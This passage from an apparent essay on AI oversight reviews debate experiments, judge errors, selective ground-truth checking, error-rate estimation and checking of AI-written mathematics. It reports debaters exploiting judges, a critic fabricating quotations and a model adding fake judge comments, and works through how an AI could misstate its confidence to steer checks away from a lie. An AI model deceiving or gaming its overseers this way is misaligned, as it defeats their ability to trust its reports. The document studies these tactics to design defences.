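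Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. They describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Wells and colleagues started with a model that had already nearly mastered the problems, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

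A further test suggests that the judge was the bottleneck. Bob learned to classify solutions well when the researchers rewarded him for matching the true answers, but he made slow progress when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. He could often tell who was right but had no easy way to prove it to this judge. A single trustworthy check per debate might have given him one.

### People and models with mistaken beliefs

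Human judges also make systematic errors, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) designed the experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* around them. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and recruited people so that about half started with a false general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific claim in three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The debaters had no hidden documents and the experiment supplied no verified quotations, so the judges had to rely mostly on the arguments and what they already knew.

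The five experiments had 507 participants. In one, people answered a question, read a debate on their own, and answered again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued one side instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right beforehand and 53 right afterwards. The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but the group started unusually low, and its final accuracy isn't clearly better than guessing because the margin of error for a group that size is about ten points. Another group read debates and then discussed them together. Its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, but that gain wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests.

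The model judges gave mixed results. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not quite significant), and the small Gemma 3 model fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models already knew most of the answers, so a debater arguing for the false side had more room to lower their accuracy than that of people who started out right less than half the time. When the researchers planted a true or false belief in the prompt, so that models also started near 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by about ten points and GPT-4o by seven. The paper's title seems too strong, because some weaker models correct themselves, but not dependably.

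Carro and colleagues also tested a possible defence against judges' systematic errors. They cite Voudouris and colleagues (2026), who show theoretically that a dishonest debater can win by exploiting errors a judge makes consistently, and who suggest that a varied jury might help. If a judge always favours longer answers, for example, repeating the debate before that same judge would repeat the bias.

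Weighting human judges' votes by their confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, and discussion after the debate did not improve it further. Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, increasing the panel from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement, and forcing them to agree made the verdicts worse. Judges in the minority tended to give in, and in these panels those with the right answer gave in more often than those with the wrong one. Discussion helped only when the panel contained different models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% with seven judges. This fits the theory, but a panel of seven costs about seven times as much as one judge.

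### Debate or a larger budget

More judges or more rounds use more computing, so it is easy to mistake the effect of extra computing for a benefit of debate. A side study in *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which is about a method for creating maths problems, is a clear example. GPT-5.2 had to accept or reject 195 proposed answers to 58 hard competition problems. A single judge made one call to the model per answer. In the "debate" version, five copies with different checking instructions discussed each answer for up to five rounds, and the system accepted it if at least three copies explicitly supported it.

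| Average of three runs | One judge | Five-agent debate |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls per answer | 1 | up to 25 |
| Share of accepted answers that were right | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 137 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 58 | 27.7 | 21.0 |

Voting alone could produce much of this impressive improvement. The single judge accepted about 18% of wrong answers and 52% of right ones. If five such judges voted without reading each other's arguments, and their errors were independent, at least three would accept a wrong answer about 4% of the time and a right one about 54% of the time. About 84% of the accepted answers would then be right. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would probably be lower. Measuring how much lower would require an experiment with a vote and no discussion, which the table doesn't include.

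Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the gain reflects both the exchange of arguments and the larger budget. "Debate" also has a different meaning here, since none of the five agents had to defend a fixed side and all were instructed to find the truth. Their 25 calls were to a language model, so the larger budget didn't include any comparison with ground truth.

Elasky and colleagues handled this better, at least on the programming problems, where they gave the version without a critic a comparable amount of computing. Kenton and colleagues' debate version needed more training steps to reach its peak, partly because Alice and Bob shared each batch. But training longer without Bob reduced accuracy, so extra training alone can't explain the benefit of including him.

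### Whether the judge found the real flaw

A judge who rejects a bad argument may have found its flaw, believed an invented one, or guessed, and all three count as successes in an accuracy score. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note in *FindTheFlaws* that oversight researchers have mostly measured whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less often whether they identify the actual flaw. A judge who rejects arguments for bad reasons may do well on one set of problems and badly on the next.

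The researchers assembled five sets of questions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, a constructed language. Each set includes long solutions that experts have confirmed as correct or marked as flawed, usually noting where or what the error is. A model has to judge whether a solution is correct and explain any error, and it is scored separately on each task. Another model scores the explanation by comparing it with the expert's. In one of the coding tests, every argument reaches the right verdict about a program but misidentifies the bug. The model gets credit only for explaining what is wrong with the argument, not for recognising that the verdict is right.

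In the transcripts from Elasky and colleagues, the reviewer described between 30% and 75% of the weakest judge's correct rejections as "lucky", depending on the format, because the judge, Qwen3-4B, hadn't done the work that would justify them. If half of a judge's correct rejections are lucky, its accuracy is weak evidence of how it would handle a debater who had learned what triggers a rejection.

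Judging only the final answer also makes the results harder to interpret. Kenton and colleagues asked judges whether Alice's final answer was right, whatever the quality of her reasoning. A judge who found a real mistake in her working and rejected the solution would be marked wrong if her answer happened to be correct. To avoid this, the judge would have to solve the problem independently, which is much harder than spotting one bad step. Elasky and colleagues describe a maths example in which a critic approved the crucial step of a solution without verifying it, and still got the verdict right because the final number was correct.

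Finding the real flaw helps a judge decide what to check more than reaching a correct verdict does, because a judge who merely suspects that an argument is wrong still doesn't know which part to check.

### An experiment that varies the number of checks

Of these experiments, only the pixel game compared different amounts of ground truth, four pixels and six, under otherwise similar conditions. The studies with language models changed the debaters, the judge, the prompt or the number of rounds, but none varied only the number of program runs or look-ups the judge could use. They therefore can't show whether a second check is worth as much as the first, or how many random checks a good opponent replaces.

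An experiment could start with a few hundred long arguments whose claims a tool can check. Half would be sound, and half would contain a flaw that experts have already located. Each judge would get 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 checks. In the first condition, a program would pick the claims to check at random. In the second, the judge would pick them alone, and in the third, the judge would pick them after hearing from a critic. In the fourth, the critic would only name a claim, without arguing, to separate the effect of pointing to a claim from the effect of persuasion. Every condition would have the same number of model calls, so a judge without a critic could use the extra calls to think longer.

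Judges with no checks would show what the arguments achieve by themselves, and comparing them with judges who have one check would show what a little ground truth adds. The researchers could use the formula for random checks to express the results as an equivalent number of random checks. In the 40-claim report with 2 false claims, an opponent who leads the judge to a false claim 60% of the time with a single check does about as well as 15 random checks. To distinguish a 60% success rate from 70% with reasonable reliability, the researchers would need about 360 flawed arguments per condition, or fewer if they used the same arguments in every condition.

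The critics would also need training against the judge, because untrained critics may not invent evidence. Bob began fabricating quotations only after he had learned what this judge would believe. Repeating the training with one free look-up per debate would show whether the possibility of a check stops critics from inventing evidence or only teaches them to invent evidence that the look-up can't test.

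## Choosing what to check with cheap signals

Training a critic against the judge can help find the weak points of an argument, but the judge often has signals that take less effort to get. The AI can state how confident it is in each claim. The judge can ask it the same question ten times and see whether the answers agree, or have a second AI mark every claim as true or false. Any of these signals can be wrong, but they take far less time and effort than an experiment or an expert's review. Active verification means using them to decide which claims to check against ground truth.

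### When a check is worth its cost

Let p now be the chance that a claim is false, H the harm if the judge acts on it anyway, and c the cost of checking it. A judge who skips the check loses pH on average. A judge who makes the check pays c and, if the check always gives the right answer, avoids the harm. So the check is worth making when

pH > c.

If the check detects only a share d of false claims, the left side shrinks to pdH. The rule also assumes that the judge would accept the claim without a check. When a claim is 95% likely to be false, the judge can usually drop it instead of paying to check it.

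In the earlier example of a training scheme study, 66 of 99 papers support the AI's statistical model. Suppose a council would waste £50,000 if it expanded the scheme because of a false conclusion, and that cheap signals give the chances in the second column.

| Claim | Chance it is false | Harm a check could prevent | Average saving | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particular paper supports the model | 40% | £0 | £0 | £40 |
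| A date in a footnote is right | 20% | £20 | £4 | £5 |
| The code computes what the study describes | 4% | £50,000 | £2,000 | £300 |
| The data are genuine | 1% | £50,000 | £500 | £400 |

The claim about the paper is the most doubtful, but checking it gains the judge nothing. If the paper does not support the model, 65 others still do, so the verdict stands. (The discovery might make the judge suspicious of those 65, which would give the check some value.) The code is ten times less likely to be wrong, yet it is by far the best thing to check. Checking the data is only just worthwhile. If the check detected fabricated data half the time, it would save £250 on average, which is less than it costs.

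With a fixed budget, the judge should start by checking the code, which again saves the most per pound. If the code fails, the conclusion loses its support and the judge needn't pay to check the data.

Li and colleagues' debate protocol would check the data and the code equally often, because it guards against the worst case and doesn't estimate p. The rule here can save a lot of checks, but how well it works depends on how accurate its estimates of p are.

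### Experiments with selective checking

Qu (2026), *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, describes a system that limits calls to a verifier, a model trained to score single steps of a solution. A small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, proposes several possible next steps for a competition maths problem. The system discards malformed steps, such as those that use an undefined symbol, without calling the verifier. It then scores the remaining steps by how promising they look and decides how many of the top ones to verify. It verifies more when these scores are widely spread, which Qu treats as a sign of uncertainty. This is the opposite of what one might expect, since close scores are harder to tell apart.

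The system solved 55.2% of 500 problems with an average of 44.8 calls per problem. Beam search, which keeps the four best partial solutions at every step, solved 51.8% with 64 calls. The system used 30% fewer calls, although the abstract's figure is 44%.

Verifying every proposed step took 64 calls and solved 45.0%. Discarding malformed steps raised this to 47.6% with 58 calls, and ranking the rest raised it to 51.8% with 54. Qu credits the final improvement to varying the number of calls from step to step, but the full system also seems to add a second ranking score, so the two effects are hard to separate. Surprisingly, fewer checks gave better answers, possibly because the verifier makes mistakes and each extra call is another chance to accept a wrong step.

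*Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a method for deciding whether to check a whole answer. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, attempts a problem using at most 4,096 tokens. A separate program then predicts from the attempt whether a second look would repair it. If so, the same model runs at least two checks on its answer, such as substituting it back into the equations, and changes the answer only if they fail. The table compares this method with three simpler policies on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH500.

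| Policy | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens per problem | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 59.0% | 4,313 | 93.4% | 1,180 |
| Check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 93.4% | 2,932 |
| Check selected answers | 76.3% | 7,104 | 94.5% | 1,335 |
| No check, first attempt up to 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 5,124 | 94.5% | 1,157 |

On MATH500, the program sent 48% of answers for checking, which cut the tokens used on checks by 27%. The small gain in accuracy over checking everything could be chance. Checks also turned right answers into wrong ones less often, in 1.0% of cases instead of 2.2%, and this benefit is more reliable. But a longer first attempt did just as well with fewer tokens, so the judge should perhaps first ask whether the AI had enough time to do the work properly.

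The GSM8K results show why selection helped. The token limit had cut off 38 of the 1,319 attempts. Checking raised the number of correct answers among those 38 from 6 to 20, but it lost about as many correct answers among the completed attempts. The selective policy avoided those losses by checking only 3% of answers. For choosing which answers to check, a simple formula based on features such as length and whether the attempt had finished did almost as well as a trained language model.

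When a check can make a right answer wrong, the rule must include that risk. If both kinds of error do equal harm, checking helps only when p times the chance of correcting a wrong answer exceeds (1 − p) times the chance of making a right one wrong, by enough to justify the check. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. Judging from these figures, a check had about an 8% chance of making a right answer wrong and about the same chance of correcting a wrong one. Accuracy fell because right answers were about three times as common as wrong ones.

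Neither experiment used ground truth. Qu's verifier is a trained model and Dip and colleagues' model checks itself, so they saved computing rather than program runs or expert hours. A ground-truth check would do less damage to right answers, so a wasted one should be less harmful, but it would still use up a program run or an expert's time.

### Learned step checkers

Step checkers like Qu's have to learn from ground truth at some point. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) analyse how many mistakes a checker makes while it learns and how its remaining errors affect the finished argument. A checker makes a soundness mistake when it accepts a wrong step and a completeness mistake when it rejects a right one.

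This analysis assumes that a known set of candidates includes a perfect checker, and that an oracle reveals the truth after each verdict. The checker can learn quickly by following the majority of the candidates that have not yet been wrong. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates drop out, so with 1,024 candidates the checker makes at most 10 mistakes. Some of these may be soundness mistakes, in which it accepts a wrong step. To rule those out, the checker must reject any step that even one remaining candidate rejects, and each of its mistakes may then eliminate only one candidate.

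For example, suppose exactly one of 1,024 possible steps is wrong, and each candidate rejects a different one. The cautious checker may reject 1,023 right steps before it knows which is wrong. If it is allowed one soundness mistake, it can accept every step until it accepts the wrong one, and the oracle's correction then identifies the perfect candidate. This is worthwhile during training, when the oracle corrects the mistake before anyone relies on the argument.

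A good checker can make a weak model much more reliable. Suppose an argument needs 20 steps and a model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. Without a checker, the model gets the whole argument right about once in a million attempts. If it retries every step that a perfect checker rejects, it needs about two tries per step, or 40 in total.

Balcan and colleagues prove that, with a learned checker, the share of new problems on which the system gives a wrong argument is at most the checker's soundness error. Completeness errors mostly lead the system to answer "I don't know". The theorem requires that one of the candidate checkers be perfect and that new problems come from the same source as the training problems. The model must also have some minimum chance of finding a correct next step, or the system will often give up. The oracle may have to label a great many steps during training,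 but the system needs no ground truth afterwards.

A checker's training has to include situations that its own mistakes create. In one construction by Balcan and colleagues, the model is likely to propose a particular wrong step after a checker has rejected a right one, and almost never proposes it otherwise. A perfect checker never rejects a right step, so its transcripts will probably not contain that wrong step. Balcan and colleagues prove that a new checker trained on those transcripts must either reject many right steps or accept wrong ones far more often than a checker trained on its own mistakes.

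Throughout, the model can react to the checker's verdicts within a problem, but how it reacts is fixed. So the theorem doesn't cover a model whose later training rewards it for getting past the checker.

### Estimating the error rate from targeted checks

A judge who aims checks at doubtful claims finds more errors, but can no longer read the AI's overall error rate from the results. Suppose an AI has made 1,000 claims, and a signal marks 100 of them as doubtful. If 30 of the doubtful claims and 20 of the other 900 are false, the true error rate is 5%. The judge checks half of the doubtful claims and one in twenty of the rest, for a total of 95 checks. In a typical sample, 15 of the 50 doubtful claims are false, and so is 1 of the other 45. The raw error rate in the sample is 16 in 95, or 17%.

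To correct this, the judge weights each false claim by the inverse of its chance of selection. If π is the chance that the judge checks a particular claim, and n is the number of claims in the batch, the estimate is

(1/n) × the sum of 1/π over the false claims found.

Each doubtful claim had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so the 15 false ones count as 30. The other false claim had a 1 in 20 chance, so it counts as 20. The total is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Other draws would give different answers, but the method is right on average if every claim has some chance of selection. A false claim with probability π of being selected adds 1/π to the total when it is selected and nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average.

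Targeting helps the judge find errors much more than it improves the estimate of the error rate. With 95 uniform random checks, the judge would have found about 5 false claims instead of 16, but the standard error would have been about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.0 under targeting. The targeted estimate is this uncertain because the one false claim found outside the doubtful group counts for 20, so finding none or two would have changed the estimate a lot. Checking 24 doubtful claims and 71 others would reduce the standard error to 1.7 points, but would find only about 9 false claims. A judge therefore has to decide whether the checks are mainly for catching errors or for measuring how common they are.

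### Combining an AI judge with real checks

The signal can also contribute to the estimate directly. Suppose a second AI marks each of the 1,000 claims as true or false. Write f for its mark on a claim (1 for false, 0 for true), and y for the truth. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use the estimate

(1/n) × [the sum of f over all claims + the sum of (y − f)/π over the checked claims].

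The first sum uses the AI's marks as they are, and the second uses the real checks to correct them. When every claim is equally likely to be checked, this is the same as an earlier method called prediction-powered inference.

Suppose the AI marks 80 of the 1,000 claims as false, or 8%. The judge checks 100 claims at random and finds that 5 are false. The AI had marked 4 of these as false, missed 1, and marked 4 true claims in the sample as false. The correction is (1 − 4)/100, or −3 percentage points, so the estimate is again 5%.

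In this case, giving the AI's marks full weight adds noise and makes the estimate less precise. The standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 2.2 if the judge had ignored the marks. A refinement weights the marks by how useful they are, here a little under a half. The standard error then falls to about 1.8 points, as if the judge had made 150 checks instead of 100 without using the marks.

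Zrnic and Candès also work out which claims to check to get the most precise estimate. The judge should check each claim with a probability proportional to the typical size of the AI's error on claims of that kind, and so rarely check where the AI is reliably right. In tests on opinion polls, census data and protein research, this method needed fewer labels than ordinary random sampling, in the best cases by 80% or more.

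### The limits of an AI judge

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a much less encouraging result about AI judges in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. They show that a judge's marks, however many there are, can at most double the value of the true labels. The theorem applies when outputs are simply right or wrong, true labels are collected at random, and estimates are correct on average. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model under evaluation is right.

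With a judge's marks, n true labels can be worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) labels without them, where ρ is the correlation between the marks and the truth. If the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model, ρ² is at most one half, because the judge has to signal where the model is wrong and the noise from its own mistakes is at least as large as that signal.

The example above meets the condition. The AI's claims are right 95% of the time, and so are the second AI's marks. Here ρ² is 0.37, so even unlimited marks could make 100 checks only as informative as 159 checks without marks. A high agreement rate is poor evidence that a judge is useful, because a judge that called every claim true would also agree with the truth 95% of the time and would add no information.

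Dorner and colleagues tested models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and a test of chatbot answers. The best possible gain was less than a factor of two in nearly all cases, and often much smaller. The exceptions were mostly strong models judging much weaker ones.

The theorem's ceiling rises from two to eight if the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the model. A judge may be that accurate on long arguments, because checking a step is often easier than finding it. The theorem doesn't cover targeted sampling, which is one reason Zrnic and Candès could report larger savings. Another is that their predictors weren't judging models better than themselves.

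The second AI can't double the value of a label for estimating an error rate, but that limit doesn't apply to finding errors. The AI marked 80 claims as false. If its record in the sample is typical, half of those are false, so checking one of them has a 50% chance of finding an error, ten times the 5% chance for a random check.

Another way to save labels is to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the judge's true and false positive rates in its estimate. In the example, the second AI marks 80% of false claims as false, along with about 4% of true ones. If it marked 12% of a new batch as false and these rates still held, the estimated share of false claims in the batch would be about 10%, with no new checks needed.

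The rates may not hold for a different model, though. Dorner and colleagues describe a judge marking yes-or-no answers from models that get right everything the judge gets right, and more. The more questions such a model gets right, the lower the judge scores it, because each additional right answer contradicts the judge's own. An overseer who reused the old rates on a more capable model could therefore conclude that it was worse.

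### Testing the AI's stated confidence

The rule at the start of this section needs a value for p, and the simplest source is the AI's own confidence. This works if the AI is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that 90% of the claims it gives 90% confidence are true. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) asks how many ground-truth labels it takes to test this.

Let ε be the AI's error rate and m the number of labelled claims, drawn at random. Let L be the steepest rate at which the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. Wang proves that the best possible estimate of the average gap has an error of about

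(Lε/m)^(1/3),

ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor that the proof leaves open. The theorem assumes that L is finite, that the labels are independent, and that the AI's confidence is mostly close to its average accuracy.

Wang sums this up as "better models are harder to audit", which is true when precision is measured relative to the error rate. The formula gives a smaller absolute error when ε is smaller, but a gap of one percentage point matters much more for an AI that is wrong 1% of the time than for one that is wrong 10% of the time. The number of labels needed to measure the gap to within a fixed fraction of the error rate grows like L/ε², so cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% requires about a hundred times as many labels.

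Choosing which confidence levels to test reduces the error to about √(ε/m), so the same improvement in the AI requires only ten times as many labels. Wang found roughly the predicted advantage for three language models on a large general-knowledge test.

For a chain of K components that feed into each other, the bound on the number of labels grows like L^K. With L = 2 and ten components, that factor is 1,024. The bound assumes the distortions build up in the worst possible way, and the only real chain Wang tested had two components.

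Wang also claims that self-evaluation without true labels gives "exactly zero information" about calibration. The proof compares two worlds in which the AI and the judge produce the same outputs but the truth differs, so no judge who sees only the outputs can tell them apart. This holds in the worst case, where the truth can vary independently of everything the judge sees. But an AI judge that can do arithmetic has some information about whether a calculation is right. In Wang's own tests, higher confidence went with higher accuracy in all three models, so confidence can still help rank claims even when the exact percentages are unreliable.

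The exact percentages matter most for claims that could do great harm. In the training-scheme example, checking the code costs £300 and could prevent a loss of £50,000, so the judge should skip the check only if p, the probability that the code is wrong, is below 0.6%. By the rule of three, establishing an error rate that low takes 500 checks on similar code with no errors found. Checking the code itself is much cheaper, whatever confidence the AI states.

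### When the AI shapes the signal

Using a signal to choose what to check can be worse than checking at random if the AI manipulates the signal. Suppose an AI has told one lie in a report of 40 claims and knows that the judge will check the five claims with the lowest stated confidence. It can state the lie with complete confidence and express mild doubt about five true claims. The judge will then never catch the lie, whereas five random checks would catch it one time in eight.

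Other signals are harder for an AI to manipulate, but not impossible. Asking the same question ten times reveals guesses, but an AI that lies consistently will give the same answer every time. An AI can also fool a second AI, as in the earlier experiment where a model in training learned to add fake comments from the judge to its solutions.

One response is to reserve some checks for random selection, like the floor that stopped models from avoiding audits by staying silent. If the judge in this example draws two of the five checks at random from all 40 claims, those two have a 5% chance of catching the lie wherever the AI puts it. The judge can raise that chance by drawing only from claims that could overturn the conclusion on their own. If there are 8 of these, and the lie has to be one of them to be useful, two random checks among them catch it 25% of the time. The AI can easily misstate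 its confidence, but it has less control over which claims the conclusion depends on, especially if both sides agreed on the aggregator beforehand.

Random checks also protect the estimate of the error rate. Zrnic and Candès point out that if a model reports almost no uncertainty where its errors are large, the estimate becomes extremely unstable. They recommend setting each claim's chance of a check to

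(1 − τ) × the targeted chance + τ × the uniform chance,

where τ is the share of the budget reserved for random checks. When they have no past data to guide the choice, their default is τ = 0.5.

Suppose the signal marks 900 of 1,000 claims as safe, and an AI hides 50 lies among those 900. If the judge checks 1% of the claims marked safe and 86% of the others, the judge has a 61% chance of missing every lie. If the judge finds one, that lie counts as 100 false claims and raises the estimated error rate to 10%, twice the true rate. The estimate is still correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off. With τ = 0.5 and the same total of 95 checks, the chance of missing every lie falls to 7%.

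The random checks also test whether the signal is reliable. Suppose the AI gives 99% confidence to each of 60 randomly checked claims, and 4 of them are false. If its confidence were accurate, 4 or more false claims would turn up in fewer than 1 in 200 such samples. After a result like this, the judge should stop using the AI's confidence to choose checks.

However, an AI could report its confidence honestly in a thousand routine reports and misstate it only once, when a lie was especially valuable. Testing its past confidence would not reveal this. For the few claims that could do the most harm, the judge should therefore base p on the worst plausible case instead of the signal, which will usually mean checking those claims every time.

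## How scarce checks are spent in practice

In the cases below, people had more AI output than they could check, and none of them seem to have ranked claims by the chance of an error and the harm it would do. Some checked what interested them, while others followed a schedule or checked wherever two answers disagreed. The cases show how much work checks take and what kinds of error they find, but they can't show how many errors everyone missed. Nobody compared two ways of choosing what to check, using the same claims and the same number of checks.

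### Who reads 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Giving every manuscript two expert referees, as the First Proof organisers did for their 39 solutions, would take 1,444 referee reports.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 others that needed repairs. That makes at least 17 faulty manuscripts, or 2.4% of the 722, since the count includes only errors that somebody found.

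The sign error also shows why it helps to know which papers depend on which. Checking one construction was enough to judge three manuscripts. The release also includes a 62-page proof about whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. That proof depends on two other new results in the release that nobody had confirmed by 10 October. A referee who started with the 62 pages could find every step valid and still not know whether the theorem was true.

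Outside OpenAI, mathematicians mostly chose for themselves what to read. The most famous result, a 199-page proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, attracted attention at once, and someone outside the company soon repeated the computer check of the Lean proof. Others read papers close to their own work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two very different problems. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, went through 38 of the 372 problems looking for reusable ideas, and didn't compile any of the Lean code. Some mathematicians didn't want the work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the Association for Human Mathematics, which complained that mathematicians had not asked for it. He disagrees with the group, but the checking does depend on volunteers.

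Reading whatever is famous or familiar is a good way to learn new mathematics, but a poor way to estimate the error rate of the whole release. A dull paper with a false lemma could go unread for years. If mathematicians instead refereed 60 manuscripts chosen at random and found no errors, they could estimate that fewer than about 5% of all the manuscripts are faulty. This would take 120 referee reports.

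Two teams could also estimate how many faulty papers they had both missed by refereeing the same papers without conferring. Suppose one team found errors in 20 papers and the other in 15, with 10 papers on both lists. The second team caught half of the papers that the first team caught, so it probably caught about half of all the faulty ones. That suggests there are about 30 faulty papers. The teams found 25 between them, so they both missed about 5. The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to miss the same errors.

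Developers also choose what to check before they publish. For the earlier First Proof challenge, OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that people picked the best of a few attempts for some problems and that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that one attempt seemed likely to be correct until experts and others criticised it. Picking the most convincing attempt may also favour attempts with persuasive errors.

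### What a Lean proof leaves to check

About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. None of the three withdrawn papers had any. When a Lean proof is complete, people only need to check that the formal statement means what the paper says, unless Lean itself has a bug, as it did earlier this year. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the papers. A month later, the Xena post reported that nobody had yet done so systematically, though its author saw no reason to expect failures.

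The blog gives an example of how a formal statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean using its natural numbers, but these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Lean would accept it as meaningful, but nobody could prove it.

A proof therefore protects against misstatements that make a theorem false, but not against a true statement that is weaker than the one in the paper. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't include the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. After reading about this, the mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer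 (2026) suggested that the paper on the homotopy hypothesis had the same gap.

Smaller gaps take more careful reading to find. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) mentions an OpenAI manuscript that requires a certain geometric object to be two-dimensional. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that the Lean version omits this requirement.

Even finding out what a formal statement means can take a lot of work. The Xena blog describes the company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, but the definitions that matter to its meaning take up only about 5,600 lines, or about 2%. The blog's author still hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those definitions carefully. In a project on Brownian motion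 that Qiu and colleagues cite, a program narrowed 227 linked pieces of code to 14 that a person should read.

Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. Compiling the proof took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

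People make mistakes when they compare statements, even with plenty of time. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing 50 theorem statements in Lean by hand, then reviewed each one in depth. After that, they had AI models look for errors. In 11 of the 50 statements, the models found mistakes that the human reviewers had missed. In 7 other cases, the published theorem was false as printed, usually because the paper left out a trivial assumption. Browning and colleagues fixed all the mistakes before releasing the statements, and nobody has found another since.

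If OpenAI's code misstated theorems at the same rate, about 55 of the 252 main theorems it states would be wrong. The real number is probably lower because its statements come with proofs, which rule out false ones. Browning and colleagues released theirs without proofs.

AI models can help with this work but can't yet do it alone. Qiu and colleagues asked six models whether formal statements from 18 Lean projects matched their sources. The best model judged 82.7% of 197 cases correctly, compared with the 56% it would have scored by calling every statement a mismatch. GPT-6 Astra supplied most of the reference answers, and a person decided only the uncertain cases, so the score depends partly on an AI's judgment.

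Lean also can't check where an idea came from. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that readers traced a key step in an earlier OpenAI result, from August, to papers from 2016 and 2019. A computer could have verified that step without revealing any problem with credit.

### The Jacobian counterexample

Some results can be checked without Lean or referees. The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions built from polynomials, such as one that turns three numbers x, y and z into three new ones. The Jacobian determinant, calculated from the slopes of these polynomials, describes how the function stretches space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another set of polynomials can always undo the function.

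In July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check such a counterexample, a reader calculates one determinant and then substitutes two different points to confirm that the function sends them to the same place, which means it has no inverse. Terence Tao (2026) notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the example is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

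Here, one short calculation checks the whole argument, so the judge doesn't need to choose which claims to check. It doesn't matter how the AI found the answer or whether it was honest about its reasoning. Most results can't be checked this way. Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results as counterexamples, and proving that a counterexample works can itself take a long argument.

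### AI referees

More than half of the manuscripts have no Lean code, so their cheapest available reader is another AI. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes case studies in which the AI referee OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the preprints' main conclusions survived revision.

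A proof with a false step fails as written, but its author can often repair the step and keep the theorem. The October release followed a similar pattern, with 14 repairs and 3 withdrawals. A judge who finds a false step should therefore usually ask for a correction before rejecting the theorem, and then check the correction.

Twelve rounds of checks with three AI systems found no error in an early draft of an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 55 years. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places. If each round had an independent 30% chance of catching it, all twelve would miss it only 1.4% of the time. The error may have been unusually hard to see, or the systems may tend to miss the same errors. OSVerify used GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than the GPT-6 Astra used in some of the failed rounds, so how a check is organised may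 matter as much as the model.

OSVerify's few successes are a good reason not to treat twelve clean AI reviews as twelve independent checks. But they can't show how many errors it misses or how often it raises false alarms.

### The first 500 patients in Utah

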